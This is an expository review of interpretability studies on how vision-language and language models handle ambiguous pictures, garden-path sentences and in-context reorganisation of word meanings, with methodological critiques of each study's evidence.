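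### How a verbal hint changes the answer

A model can also change its answer for the same picture after a hint such as "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter". Hints about the first letter worked better than hints about meaning. In SmolVLM, even the most effective letter hint changed the probability of a rabbit answer by less than 0.01, versus about 0.1 to 0.4 in the other three non-LLaVA models.

Hints did little to make the model name an animal that the picture did not support. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, letter hints raised the combined probability of words for the hinted animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 on ambiguous pictures. On pictures that clearly showed the other animal, it reached only 0.03 to 0.05. Takatsuki and colleagues conclude that hints bias a competition between readings that the image supports.

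A hint can change the probability of an answer more on an ambiguous picture than on a clear one without any special interaction between the hint and the ambiguity. Suppose a hint adds 3 to the logit difference in favour of "duck" whatever the picture shows. On a picture where duck and rabbit are tied, the probability of "duck" rises from 50 to 95 per cent. On a clear rabbit, where "duck" starts 6 behind, it rises from 0.2 to 5 per cent. The effects differ because the sigmoid is steepest where the two readings are tied.

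Some of the effects also look more like word associations than changes in how the model interprets the drawing. When the picture clearly showed a rabbit, the hint that the animal's name starts with "d" moved probability mainly to other animals such as deer, dog and donkey. "It's Easter" biased the model towards the rabbit, and "It's not Easter" did not reverse that bias.

LLaVA's usual prompt puts the picture before the question, and tokens cannot attend to later ones, so a hint cannot change the activations at the image tokens. That leaves two ways for the hint to work. It could make later positions draw different information from the picture, for instance more from the ears, or it could add its own information while the picture's contribution stays much the same.

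The researchers initially expected the hint to work by redirecting attention over the picture. In an attention block, each position computes a query, which the block compares with a key from each earlier position to determine how much information to take from there. If the hint redirects attention, swapping the queries between two runs should remove most of its effect. The researchers ran the model once with a useful hint and once with "It starts with 'x'.", then put the second run's queries into the first wherever text tokens attended to the picture. This removed only about 3 per cent of the hint's effect. The result was similarly small in the two other LLaVA models they could test this way.

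Replacing other activations showed that the hint's information moved from the letter to the final position mainly in layers 15 to 20, so most of it arrived before the picture made its largest contribution. But it hardly changed which parts of the picture the model used, so the evidence fits the second route better.

### Are both readings active in the vision encoder?

Agate examined an earlier stage, the activations that the vision encoder passes to the language model. The study used 83 ambiguous pictures and one model, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B. The model produced 40 captions for each picture in response to neutral prompts such as "What is in this image?", and another language model sorted the captions according to which reading of the picture they described.

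For 38 pictures, which Agate calls default-dominant, the captions clearly favoured one reading. For ten others, at least 95 per cent of the captions named neither reading, as when the model described a Necker cube as a wireframe drawing. When asked to choose between two options, the model did so for all ten. For seven, it chose one option at least 70 per cent of the time (force-dominant), and for the other three, all Necker cubes, its answers split almost evenly (force-balanced). The remaining 35 pictures fit none of these three patterns.

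The encoder processes the picture without seeing the question, so its activations must have been the same under both prompts. This shows, without any analysis of features, that the difference in the answers arose later. A forced choice does not establish Agate's further claim that the model had information about the specific readings all along. A model that could not tell whether a cube was seen from above or below would also have to pick an option, and might well split its answers evenly. Asking the same question about unambiguous cubes would show whether the model can make the distinction.

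More direct evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, which Agate trained on activations from layer 22 of the encoder. For each reading, Agate selected 15 features that separated clear pictures of that reading from clear pictures of the alternative, and averaged each set's activation on each ambiguous picture. A picture counted as having both readings active if both averages exceeded their thresholds. This was true of 50 (72 per cent) of the 69 pictures for which both feature sets were available.

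The threshold for the rabbit features is low. It is their median activation on clear pictures of ducks, so about half of those pictures exceed it. Almost all of that half would also pass the duck threshold, because the duck features separate duck pictures from rabbit pictures nearly perfectly. About half of all unambiguous duck pictures would therefore count as having both readings active, so the 72 per cent should be compared with 50 per cent, not zero.

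| Pictures | Both readings "active" | Expected if the pictures were clear |
|---|---|---|
| Duck or rabbit | 12 of 12 | about 6 |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 | about 7 |
| Young or old woman | 7 of 8 | about 4 |
| Hidden face | 10 of 15 | about 7 or 8 |
| Face or vase | 7 of 16 | about 8 |
| Schroeder stairs, seen from above or below | 1 of 4 | about 2 |

The first three groups (the duck-rabbit, the cube and the young or old woman) together give 32 out of 34, well above what clear pictures would produce. The other three give 18 out of 35, no better than chance by this standard. So there is fairly good evidence that both readings are active in the first three groups, and none for the rest.

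Even the good cases need a further control. Many of the clear pictures came from an image generator, while classic illusions are mostly drawings, and this difference in style might activate both sets of features more strongly without any ambiguity. Comparisons with randomly chosen features, or with clear pictures drawn in the style of the illusions, could rule this out, but the study includes no random-feature baseline. It also depends on a single training run of the autoencoder. A stricter threshold, such as the level exceeded by only 5 per cent of clear pictures of the other reading, would make the counts much easier to interpret.

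### Pushing the encoder towards the other reading

Steering can test whether stronger evidence for the missing reading changes the caption. Agate averaged the directions of the 15 features for one reading, added the result to the encoder's activations at six strengths, and generated one caption per picture at each strength. A result counted only if the captions stayed about as fluent as before.

Without steering, the model described 11 of the 12 duck-rabbits as ducks. The strongest steering towards the rabbit produced rabbit captions for four of the 12, the 33 per cent success rate that the study reports. But the weakest steering, 32 times smaller, already produced two. Going from the weakest to the strongest therefore raised the count by two, and resampling the captions could easily change that. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would help to show whether the rabbit direction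 was responsible.

Results were similarly mixed for pictures with a hidden face. Steering towards one reading raised its share from 30 to 60 per cent, but steering towards the other left its share unchanged at 50 per cent.

For the picture of the young or old woman, no push produced a caption that chose either reading. The captions did change, for example by mentioning exaggerated eyelashes and a large hair accessory, so the pushes reached the language model. Agate concludes that the model decides between the readings after the vision encoder.

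A simpler possible explanation is that steering changed the woman's apparent age without giving the model a reason to mention it. The prompt asked for a description and did not mention age, and without steering none of the captions chose between young and old. Steering the same pictures while asking "Is this a young woman or an old woman?" would test this. If the answers shifted in the direction of the steering, the encoder would be contributing to the choice after all.

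The study also labels this group inconsistently. It calls the group force-balanced in the abstract and the steering results, but in the behavioural results it uses that term only for the three Necker cubes and puts the young or old woman among the force-dominant pictures. If the labels in the behavioural results are right, the study did not steer any force-balanced pictures and has no basis for its contrast between default-dominant and force-balanced cases.

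Intervening later, in the attention heads, may be more effective. In 2026, Ma and colleagues released AmbiBench, a much larger collection of ambiguous images. According to Agate, it contains 2,238 images, and the team raised the accuracy of the small model InternVL3-2B from 29 to 42 per cent by amplifying certain "perceptual-switch" heads. *AmbiBench Metadata* lists nine categories, including camouflage, colour and motion as well as bistable pictures. The reference answer for a bistable picture can be a pair such as "duck; rabbit". A higher score could therefore mean that the model found hidden objects more often, or listed both readings more often, without switching between them. Separate scores for the bistable pictures would make the result more relevant here.

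### When the picture leaves out the answer

A picture can also be ambiguous because the relevant information is missing. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated over 800 pictures of people at work in 15 occupations, with faces hidden or obscured and no visible sign of gender. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

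Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when describing what the person was doing. When the question asked them to guess "male" or "female", all four answered "male" for most occupations, including many in which most US workers are women. Women make up 92 per cent of hairdressers, for example, but the models answered "male" for 88 to 97 per cent of the pictures of hairdressers.

To look for a female association inside the models, the researchers projected each image token's activation into the space the model uses for words. They found the 20 nearest entries in a list of 42 gendered words and scored the token from −1 (all 20 male) to +1 (all 20 female). A picture's score was the average of the 5 per cent of its tokens with the strongest scores in either direction. In pictures with visible men and women, the score correctly identified them, and it was close to zero for scenes without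 people.

Nurses and make-up artists had female scores through most of the network. Scores for another group, including florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, leaned female in the middle layers and then fell sharply, in some cases becoming male by the last layer. The models mostly answered "male" for this group. Firefighters and construction workers had male scores throughout, and most of these scores grew stronger with depth. A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning showed a milder form of the same pattern, so instruction tuning did not create it.

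Marin-Llobet and colleagues interpret the late drop as a filter that suppresses female signals and lets male ones through. The scores also fit a general drift towards male in the later layers, which would weaken female scores and strengthen male ones without singling out either. Following pictures with no people through the same layers would help distinguish the two explanations.

Also, the late drop in the female score at the image tokens may come too late to influence the answer. The model computes its answer at the last text position, which collects information from the image tokens through attention. Once it has collected that information, later changes at the image tokens cannot affect the answer, and the last layer's outputs at those tokens play no part in it.

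The interventions give a clearer result about the middle layers. In Qwen2-VL, the researchers removed a male-female direction from the image tokens at layer 16. With 20 pictures per occupation, the number of "female" answers fell from 13 to 6 for nurses and from 12 to 8 for preschool teachers. The answers for firefighters did not change, but none were "female" to begin with, so the number could not have fallen. Removing a random direction would be a better control.

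The researchers did include a random control when they added a female direction instead. In three occupations with female scores but mostly "male" answers, increasing the push at the middle layers of Qwen2-VL raised the share of "female" answers from about 22 to 100 per cent. A random push of the same size changed that share by only a few percentage points. LLaVA reached about 97 per cent before stronger pushes began to degrade its text.

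Adding the same direction in the late layers had no effect, as would be expected if information from the picture had already reached the answer position. But activations are several times larger in those layers, so the same addition is relatively weaker, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the difference. Scaling the late addition to the size of the activations would be a fairer test.

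### Threshold crossing or readout change?

The rotation experiments favour a threshold crossing. Turning the picture changes the evidence for each animal in the image tokens, and the model's answer broadly follows the balance of that evidence. The gender experiment also fits this explanation. Evidence for "female" is present but too weak to overcome the model's tendency to answer "male", and adding more of it changes the answer. In both cases, the unreported reading is still represented at least as far as the language model's middle layers.

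The contrast between neutral and forced-choice questions is the best candidate for a readout change. The encoder's activations are identical for both, yet the model names neither reading in response to the neutral question and chooses one in response to the forced-choice question. It is unclear whether the later layers then retrieve information about the chosen reading or favour one of the words. Patching could test this by replacing the image tokens of an ambiguous cube with those of a clear one. If the model is using the picture, its forced choice should shift towards the clear cube's reading.

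Verbal hints change the answer while the activations for the picture stay the same, which could also indicate a readout change. But patching the queries has only a small effect, which counts against the model selecting different evidence from the picture. The hint may simply add evidence for one reading, which would make this another threshold crossing. Later layers could still combine the hint with the picture in a more complicated way after both have reached the final position. Giving the same hint at many angles of rotation would help to decide. If it shifts the logit difference by the same amount at every angle, simple addition would be enough to explain the effect.

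None of these experiments is evidence of a reorganisation, because they measure the strength of two readings rather than the distances between many pictures. In a model that receives the picture first, a question could cause a reorganisation only at the text positions after the picture.

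## Does a language model revise its reading when a sentence takes an unexpected turn?

Garden path sentences allow a more precise test of revision than pictures do, because the evidence against the first reading arrives at a single known word. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the verb "hunted" can be used with or without an object. "The deer" fits well as the object, and without a comma few readers consider anything else. But "ran" needs a subject, and only "the deer" can fill that role, so "the deer" must begin a new clause, which leaves "hunted" without an object.

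A reader or a model could deal with "ran" in at least three ways. It could have given both readings some weight from the start, and now adjust how much it gives each. It could repair the first reading by detaching "the deer" from "hunted" and keeping the rest. Or it could analyse the sentence again from the beginning, which psychologists call reanalysis.

A model can suddenly reverse its reading of a sentence just by changing the weight it gives each possible reading. For example, after "the deer" a model might give 90 per cent to the reading in which the man hunts the deer and 10 per cent to the other. If "ran" has a probability of 0.0001 under the first reading and 0.02 under the second, its total probability is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00209, of which the second reading contributes 0.002. By Bayes' rule, the second reading's weight rises from 10 to 96 per cent after that one word,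 with no separate step of revision.

### Why people may do more than change the weights

Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. In the example, "ran" has a surprisal of 8.9 bits. With a comma after "hunted" to rule out the first reading, it would be 5.6 bits. If surprisal explained reading times, people would slow down in proportion to this difference.

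Readers slow down far more when a sentence takes an unexpected turn than a language model's surprisal predicts. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) discusses sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb was upset", where the girl turns out to be the one who was fed. For the language model GPT-2, the ambiguity adds about 4 bits of surprisal around "was". In ordinary text, readers slow down by about 2 milliseconds for each extra bit, which predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds, but the measured delay is over 300.

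Language models predict a much smaller delay than people show when a sentence takes an unexpected turn, possibly because people can hold fewer readings in mind than a model can. Timkey and colleagues tested this explanation with models that build explicit sentence structures, limiting how many each model could keep to between 1 and 1,000. Tighter limits mostly raised the predicted delay, but it stayed far below the human one, even when the researchers removed every structure with the correct reading. They conclude that people probably need an additional process such as reanalysis.

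*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It reports that language models fine-tuned on garden-path sentences can match human reading delays on such sentences through surprisal alone, and still account for ordinary reading. This shows that such a model can exist, but the researchers trained it towards the delays it was meant to explain.

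The other reason is that surprisal combines the change in the weights of the two readings with how unexpected the word would have been anyway. In the example above, the change in weights accounts for only 2.9 of the 8.9 bits, and the rest arises because "ran" would have been somewhat unexpected anyway. In *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) measured only the change in a parser's probabilities for different sentence structures, and this fitted human reading times on garden path sentences better than surprisal did. A long delay may therefore reflect a large change in weights, without the reader starting again from the first word.

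### Two readings inside two small models

With a language model, researchers can look for the readings directly. Hanna and Mueller used 72 fragments, 24 of each of the following kinds.

| Fragment | Usual first reading | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | The politician signed the bill | "The bill" starts a new clause |
| The guitarist knew the song | The guitarist was familiar with the song | The guitarist knew that the song was, say, too long |
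| The woman brought the mail | The woman delivered the mail | Someone brought the mail to the woman |

They compared the probability of a punctuation mark, which fits the usual reading, with that of "was", which fits the other. Both Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b favoured the usual reading of the politician fragments and the other reading of the guitarist fragments. For fragments like the one about the woman, both probabilities could be very low, and Pythia gave the highest probability to "to", which fits either reading. The researchers dropped these fragments, leaving 48. A single word is a crude measure of a reading because "is" or "could" would also start a new clause, but adding more words made no difference in early trials.

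They then looked for the sparse autoencoder features responsible for each model's preference. Let *m* be the probability of the punctuation mark minus the probability of "was". A feature's effect is the change in *m* when its activation *a* is set to zero. Testing tens of thousands of features one by one would take too long, so Hanna and Mueller estimated each effect as

$$\text{effect} \approx a \times \text{average of } \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

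where the average runs over ten values of the activation between 0 and *a*. In Pythia, 65 features passed the threshold for the politician fragments and 155 for the guitarist fragments.

The researchers labelled these features by hand. Most features in the early layers responded to one particular word, such as "the". Some in the later layers responded to grammatical roles, such as subjects, objects or the ends of subordinate clauses. Other features had no clear meaning, and some word detectors affected the choice even though their words had no obvious bearing on it.

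To check the labels, Hanna and Mueller set the grammatical features by hand. At "signed", they switched on the end-of-clause features. At "bill", they switched those off along with the object features, and raised the subject features to 2.0. Pythia then favoured "was" over the comma. The opposite changes made it favour the usual reading of the guitarist fragments, while changing the same number of random features had almost no effect. The results were the same on a larger set of about 15,900 sentences, which is good evidence that these features influence the choice.

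The result for Gemma is less clear. In the guitarist fragments, the intervention raised the probability of a full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and cut the probability of "was" to about a billionth. The full stop became more likely than "was", but over 99 per cent of the probability went to other words, so it is hard to tell which reading the altered model was following.

### Are both readings active at once?

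On the unaltered fragments, more than half of Pythia's features for each reading were active. The features' average activations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model represents both readings, much as some vision-language models do with the duck-rabbit.

Part of this result follows from how they chose the features. The estimated effect is proportional to *a*, so a feature that was off in every fragment would have scored zero and would not have been selected. Averaging could also hide a split in which one reading was active in some fragments and the other in the rest. The shares of active features rule out a complete split of this kind, because they could not both exceed half if only one reading were active in each fragment.

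Structural probes provided a second kind of evidence, using the activations for the verb and the final noun to estimate how the two words were related, for instance whether "the bill" was the object of "signed". The probes favoured the same readings as Pythia's answers but gave some probability to the alternative in every layer. But they usually did this for unambiguous sentences too, so imprecise probes may be part of the reason.

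The list of features is also incomplete. Hanna and Mueller measured its faithfulness by keeping the listed features, switching off most of the others and checking how much of the model's preference remained. A score of 1 means the listed features reproduce the preference exactly. Pythia scored 0.20 for the guitarist fragments and 3.48 for the politician fragments, probably because the second list lacks many features favouring the usual reading. Gemma scored only 0.07 and 0.23. Reaching 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. These gaps don't undermine the steering results, but a model may still use something that is missing from the list.

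### Neither repair nor reanalysis

The fragments stop before the word that settles the reading. To study what happens after that word, Hanna and Mueller gave the models complete sentences followed by questions. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for example, the correct answer to "Did the boy smile?" is yes, and to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" it is no. Pythia scored 50 per cent because it tended to give the same answer to every question. Gemma answered 83.3 per cent correctly for the guitarist type of sentence and 70.9 per cent for the politician type (about 40 and 34 out of 48 questions).

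The researchers defined repair as reusing the features that distinguished the readings earlier. In reanalysis, the model would instead start from neutral information, such as which words occurred, and might build new grammatical features. To tell the two apart, they compared the features that most affected Gemma's choice between "Yes" and "No" with those behind its earlier choice of the next word. Shared features made up 0 per cent of the combined list for guitarist sentences and 0.2 per cent for politician sentences. Switching the earlier features on or off also had little effect on the answers.

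This is evidence against repair. The result is closer to reanalysis by the study's definitions, since Gemma did not reuse the old features. But it does not look like human reanalysis, because the main features behind the answers were unrelated to either reading and there was no sign of a new grammatical analysis. Many of these features promoted "Yes" or "No", including some that responded to phrases of agreement such as "Of course".

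The overlap of zero is weaker evidence against repair than it appears. The earlier lists had faithfulness scores of 0.07 and 0.23, so they left out most of what determined Gemma's preference, and the missing features may have contributed to the answers. Comparing "Yes" with "No" also favours features close to the final choice of word, which could exclude grammatical features that act earlier. The small effect of the interventions is better evidence, but the interventions also covered only features on the list.

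### What larger models keep of the first reading

A newer study, *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026), tests for traces of the first reading without asking any questions. It examined 24 open models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. These are closer in size to the strongest systems of late 2026, though still much less capable. The study relies on priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure after meeting it. If the reading in which the man hunts the deer persists after "ran", it should make similar structures more likely in the next sentence.

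After each garden path sentence, Ding gave the model another beginning, such as "While the nurse washed", and compared two continuations, "the baby," and ", the baby". The first makes the baby the object of "washed", and the second starts a new clause with it. Let *L* be the log odds of the first over the second. A missing comma in the opening sentence could affect *L* by itself, and so could the choice of verb, so Ding used four opening sentences, with "hunted" or "slept" and with or without a comma:

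$$A = (L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}) - (L_{\text{hunted,}} - L_{\text{slept,}})$$

"Sleep" can't take "the deer" as its object, so only "hunted" without a comma could lead a model to build the wrong reading and then drop it. *A* was positive in all 22 models in the main test and averaged 0.72, which roughly doubles the odds of making the baby the object. This average is about three-quarters of the effect of "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the man does hunt the deer.

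A model might still have learned only that this writer leaves out commas after verbs like "hunted". To test this, Ding replaced "the deer" with "they", which cannot be an object. Comparing sentences with "the deer" and "they" gave an effect of 0.47, so most of the effect depends on a noun that could be the object. Another control used the sentence "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", which contains the words "hunted the deer" although the deer cannot be the object. The effect was typically 12 per cent as large, but it reached 45 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. In the strongest models, part of the trace may therefore come from a short string of words rather than a reading of the whole sentence.

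### Where the old reading remains

A rejected reading can survive in Ding's models because "ran" cannot change the activations at earlier words. The activations for "the deer" are the same as in a sentence where the deer is the object. Any correction has to appear at "ran" or later, and it is unclear which activations the model uses when it processes the next sentence. Models that read in both directions do recompute earlier words. In *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, Storer and Zimmerman (2026) gave one such model, RoBERTa, a sentence that grew word by word, and the vectors for earlier words were disrupted near the point where the reading changed.

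Ding used activation patching in nine models, replacing the activations for "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is already the subject. On average, this left 37 per cent of the effect. In the two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, it left about 1 per cent, with margins of error of up to 22 per cent. Replacing the activations for "ran into the woods" left the average effect intact. When the replacement activations for "the deer" came from another context in which it was the object, 70 to 111 per cent of the effect remained, so patching itself did not cause the loss.

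The activations at "ran into the woods" did affect how the model processed a second garden path sentence, "While the nurse washed the baby cried". Ding measured how surprising "cried" was in that sentence. The more surprising the turn in the first sentence, the more the model seemed to expect a similar turn in the second. In eight of the nine models, patching "ran into the woods" changed this measure more than patching "the deer" did. The activations therefore hold the rejected reading at one position and the corrected one at another, and the model can use either when it processes later text.

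This complicates the definition of repair as reuse. Ding's models reuse the earlier analysis after "ran", but the reuse preserves that analysis's influence instead of correcting it. The results don't fit a reorganisation either, because the early activations never change. They come closer to a readout change, in which different kinds of later prediction use different parts of the same context.

Follow-up questions seem to measure something different from priming. The models Ding tested often answered yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?", and did so more often after the garden path sentence than after the version with a comma. But the sentences that produced the most of these errors did not produce the strongest priming. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.30 to 0.15 across ten models. So although Hanna and Mueller did not find grammatical features behind Gemma's answers, that is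 weak evidence about what happens to the first reading in other tasks.

A word can also keep influencing a model's predictions after the text explicitly corrects it. After "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", the word "Thursday" still influenced later predictions in eight of nine models, beyond the effect of merely having appeared in the text. In most models this influence passed through later positions, including the correction itself, so the mechanism differs from the one for "the deer".

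Ding chose the formula for *A* after seeing results from the first two models, which would normally be a concern, but the effect also appeared on 48 held-out sets of sentences. Some other predictions failed. For example, a stronger expectation of an object was predicted to leave a stronger trace in the surprise-based measure, but it did so in only 6 of 15 models on the held-out sentences. The evidence that the rejected reading persists is considerably stronger than the evidence about what determines how strongly it persists.

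### When a jump in features is not a jump in interpretation

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to distrust a switch from one set of active sparse autoencoder features to another as a sign that a model has revised its reading. A standard sparse autoencoder treats each word's activations separately and describes them with a small number of active features. If the activations can vary in at least as many directions as there are features allowed to be active, two almost identical activations can get different sets of features.

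An autoencoder's active feature can change abruptly even when the activations change smoothly. For example, activations might move smoothly around a circle, while the autoencoder has one feature for every ten degrees and can use only one at a time. The feature for 0 degrees is then active at 4 degrees, and the feature for 10 degrees is active at 6, so a two-degree move in the activation changes the active feature completely.

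Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits the activation at each position *t* into two parts:

$$x_t = x_{\text{predictable},t} + x_{\text{novel},t}$$

An attention mechanism estimates the predictable part from earlier positions, and a sparse autoencoder then encodes the remaining, novel part. In stories, the predictable part changed slowly and tended to stay similar within an event, while the novel part behaved much like the output of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

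The researchers applied both methods to Gemma-2-2B's activations for 50 garden path sentences and 50 controls. In the garden path sentence "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb and "the old" are the people who crew the boat. The control replaces "old" with "sailors", which removes the ambiguity. The researchers averaged the features within each phrase and measured how similar the phrases were. These similarities differed greatly between the garden path sentences and the controls with standard sparse autoencoders, but hardly differed with the predictable part.

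Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the predictable part captures the structure needed to parse the sentence correctly. But that part is built from a weighted average of earlier positions, so it may simply change too slowly to register the ambiguity. The controls also contain different words or punctuation, and ordinary features would respond to those differences whatever the reading. Gemma's activations for "The old man" are the same whether or not "the boat" follows, so they cannot contain the correction. The researchers did not intervene on either part to see whether Gemma's reading of these sentences changed.

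The warning about jumps does not depend on that interpretation. If the features change abruptly at "ran", a researcher should first check whether the original activations changed by a similar amount, and whether a second autoencoder with more active features shows the same break. The researcher could then blend the activations from before and after the apparent break and measure the probabilities of continuations that fit each reading, to see whether the model's predictions change there too. This problem is less likely to affect Hanna and Mueller's steering results, because they depend on what happened when the researchers changed the features, not on when a feature switched on.

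## Can context suddenly reorganise what familiar words mean to a model?

A garden path sentence changes the reading of a few words. A longer text can give many familiar words new roles at once. For example, it can use "apple" and "bird" as labels for places on a map that the reader has to infer from the text. "Apple" could then mean either the fruit or a place. Because many words change together, a researcher can compare the distances between their activations before and after the change, which a single ambiguous picture does not allow.

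Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, created this situation with a task they call graph tracing. A graph here is a set of points with links between some of them. The researchers placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid, and linked each word to those directly above, below and beside it. They generated the text by moving at random from word to linked word, which gave sequences such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The model receives only this text, and to continue it correctly, it has to name a neighbour of the last word. Other versions used a ring of 10 words, with text made of random neighbouring pairs, and a honeycomb of 30 words.

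Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens to get one vector per word. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions along which these vectors varied most, and plotted the words along them. As the text grew longer, the words settled into a slightly distorted grid, each close to its neighbours. In the ring version, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as one would expect of two fruits, but on opposite sides of the ring at layer 26, matching their positions in the hidden ring. Four other Llama and Gemma models gave similar results.

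### Dirichlet energy

A plot of two dimensions out of 4,096 can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured how well the full vectors matched the graph. Their measure, Dirichlet energy, adds up the squared distances between linked words:

$$E = \sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the average vector for word *i*, and *A<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if words *i* and *j* are linked and 0 otherwise. The original formula counts each pair twice, which only doubles the total. The energy is low when linked words lie close together.

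Suppose the hidden graph is a line, apple–bird–mango–plane, and the activations have only one dimension. If the words are arranged by their old meanings, the two fruits sit at 0 and 1 and the two things that fly sit at 2 and 3.

| Arrangement | apple | bird | mango | plane | Energy | Energy as a share of all squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old meanings | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 0.70 |
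| Hidden line | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Old meanings, shrunk tenfold | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

The third row has by far the lowest energy, although the words have kept their old order and only moved closer together. If every word had the same vector, the energy would be zero. The last column corrects for this by dividing the energy by the squared distances between all pairs of words, linked or not. Park and colleagues argue that the vectors did not collapse this way in their experiments, because the words stayed distinct in the plots and the energy never reached zero. They also repeated the measurement after rescaling the vectors to a fixed spread and got similar but noisier results.

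### Sudden or gradual?

The researchers measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid next words. On all three graphs, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. They conclude that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make predictions.

The order of events is weaker evidence than it seems, because the softmax can hide early gains in the valid neighbours' logits. Those logits may therefore have grown alongside the new arrangement from the start. Plotting the energy against logits instead of probabilities would give a fairer comparison.

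The paper is also inconsistent about how fast the change happens. The abstract describes a "sudden re-organization" of the representations, while the caption of the figure comparing energy with accuracy states that the model "continuously develops task representation". The clearest sign of abruptness is in the accuracy, which rises slowly with the logarithm of context length, then much faster after a bend that comes later on larger grids. Park and colleagues suggest a parallel with percolation, in which adding links to a graph at random suddenly joins most of it into one piece, but they call the analogy loose because their graphs are small. The bend is a change of slope rather than a jump, and it appears in the model's answers; the activations offer much less evidence of a sudden change.

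### When the words already have an order

Language models normally represent the days of the week as a ring in calendar order. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a different order on a new ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from it. The calendar ring remained in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth, where the energy for the new graph also fell.

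Even so, the model's answers changed. At first it predicted days that were neighbours in the calendar, but those predictions soon became much less common. With more examples, the model came to follow the new order. The old arrangement therefore still accounted for most of the variation between the words even when it no longer determined the answer.

This looks more like adding a second arrangement than replacing the first. If later layers switched from reading one pair of components to reading the other, the change of answer would be at least partly a readout change. Testing this would require altering each pair separately and seeing which answers changed, but the researchers did not report such a test for the days of the week.

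### Could the model simply be copying?

Every pair of consecutive words in a random walk is a valid step. A model that recalls what followed "apple" last time can therefore answer correctly without representing the grid at all. Park and colleagues considered this possibility and calculated how a perfect copier would perform. If words turn up at random, the chance that a particular one of *n* words has appeared within *l* tokens is

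$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

With 25 words, the calculated chance that a given word has appeared at least once is 87 per cent after 50 tokens. The model's accuracy rose differently, in slow and fast phases, so the researchers rejected copying as the explanation. But their calculation rules out only a model that copies perfectly after seeing a word once or twice. A model that copies weakly at first, while the words' ordinary associations compete, could also improve slowly.

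Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, had already described a mechanism for this kind of copying, an induction circuit made of two types of attention head. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to the current position, so in "apple bird" the position of "bird" also holds information about "apple". When "apple" comes up again, an induction head attends to positions that hold this information and raises the logit for the word it finds there, in this case "bird". If "house" has also followed "apple", the logits for both words rise.

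*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B relies on these heads in the grid task. Arditi ranked all 1,024 of its heads by how strongly they showed each pattern on repeated random text, then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero. Accuracy after about 1,000 tokens was normally 0.90. It fell to about 0.40 without the top 32 induction heads and to about 0.30 without the top 32 previous-token heads. Removing 32 other heads, chosen at random, left it at about 0.85.

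Without the 32 induction heads, accuracy fell by more than half but the words still formed a grid, so the grid is not enough for good performance. Without the previous-token heads, the grid disappeared as well.

The conference abstract of the post claims that induction circuits can fully explain the model's performance, which goes further than these results support. Without the top 32 induction heads, accuracy was still about twice the chance level of 0.19, and it kept rising with more context. Weaker copying heads or something else may account for the remaining accuracy. Removing previous-token heads could also disrupt any other computation that depends on word order.

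### How copying could produce the grid

Arditi attributes the grid to previous-token heads, which mix each word with the one before it. In a random walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours, so averaging over many occurrences gives a vector for "apple" that is a mixture of itself and its neighbours. To check this, Arditi took 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, which was enough to make a clear grid appear in the PCA plot. In the model itself, activations for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words, which fits this explanation.

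The four-word line shows why this is a problem for the energy measure. If the words start with vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, every pair is equally far apart and the normalised energy is 0.50. Adding to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors reduces the squared distances between linked words from 2 to 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and increases the squared distance between "apple" and "plane", at opposite ends, from 2 to 4. This one round of mixing is enough to lower the normalised energy to 0.18. Normalising removes the effect of shrinkage, but a drop in normalised energy could still come from either a map that the model uses or a side effect of copying.

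Arditi acknowledges that the explanation does not account for how late the grid appears. Previous-token heads work from the beginning of the text, so one round of mixing should produce the grid much earlier. The researchers average over a fixed number of recent tokens, so longer averaging cannot explain the delay, and the activations themselves must keep changing.

*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers a theory that may fill the gap. (Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original study.) In its simplified transformer, each word attends to earlier occurrences of its neighbours, so each activation contains a better average as the text grows. Every layer repeats this averaging, which removes differences that alternate from neighbour to neighbour but preserves those that change slowly across the graph.

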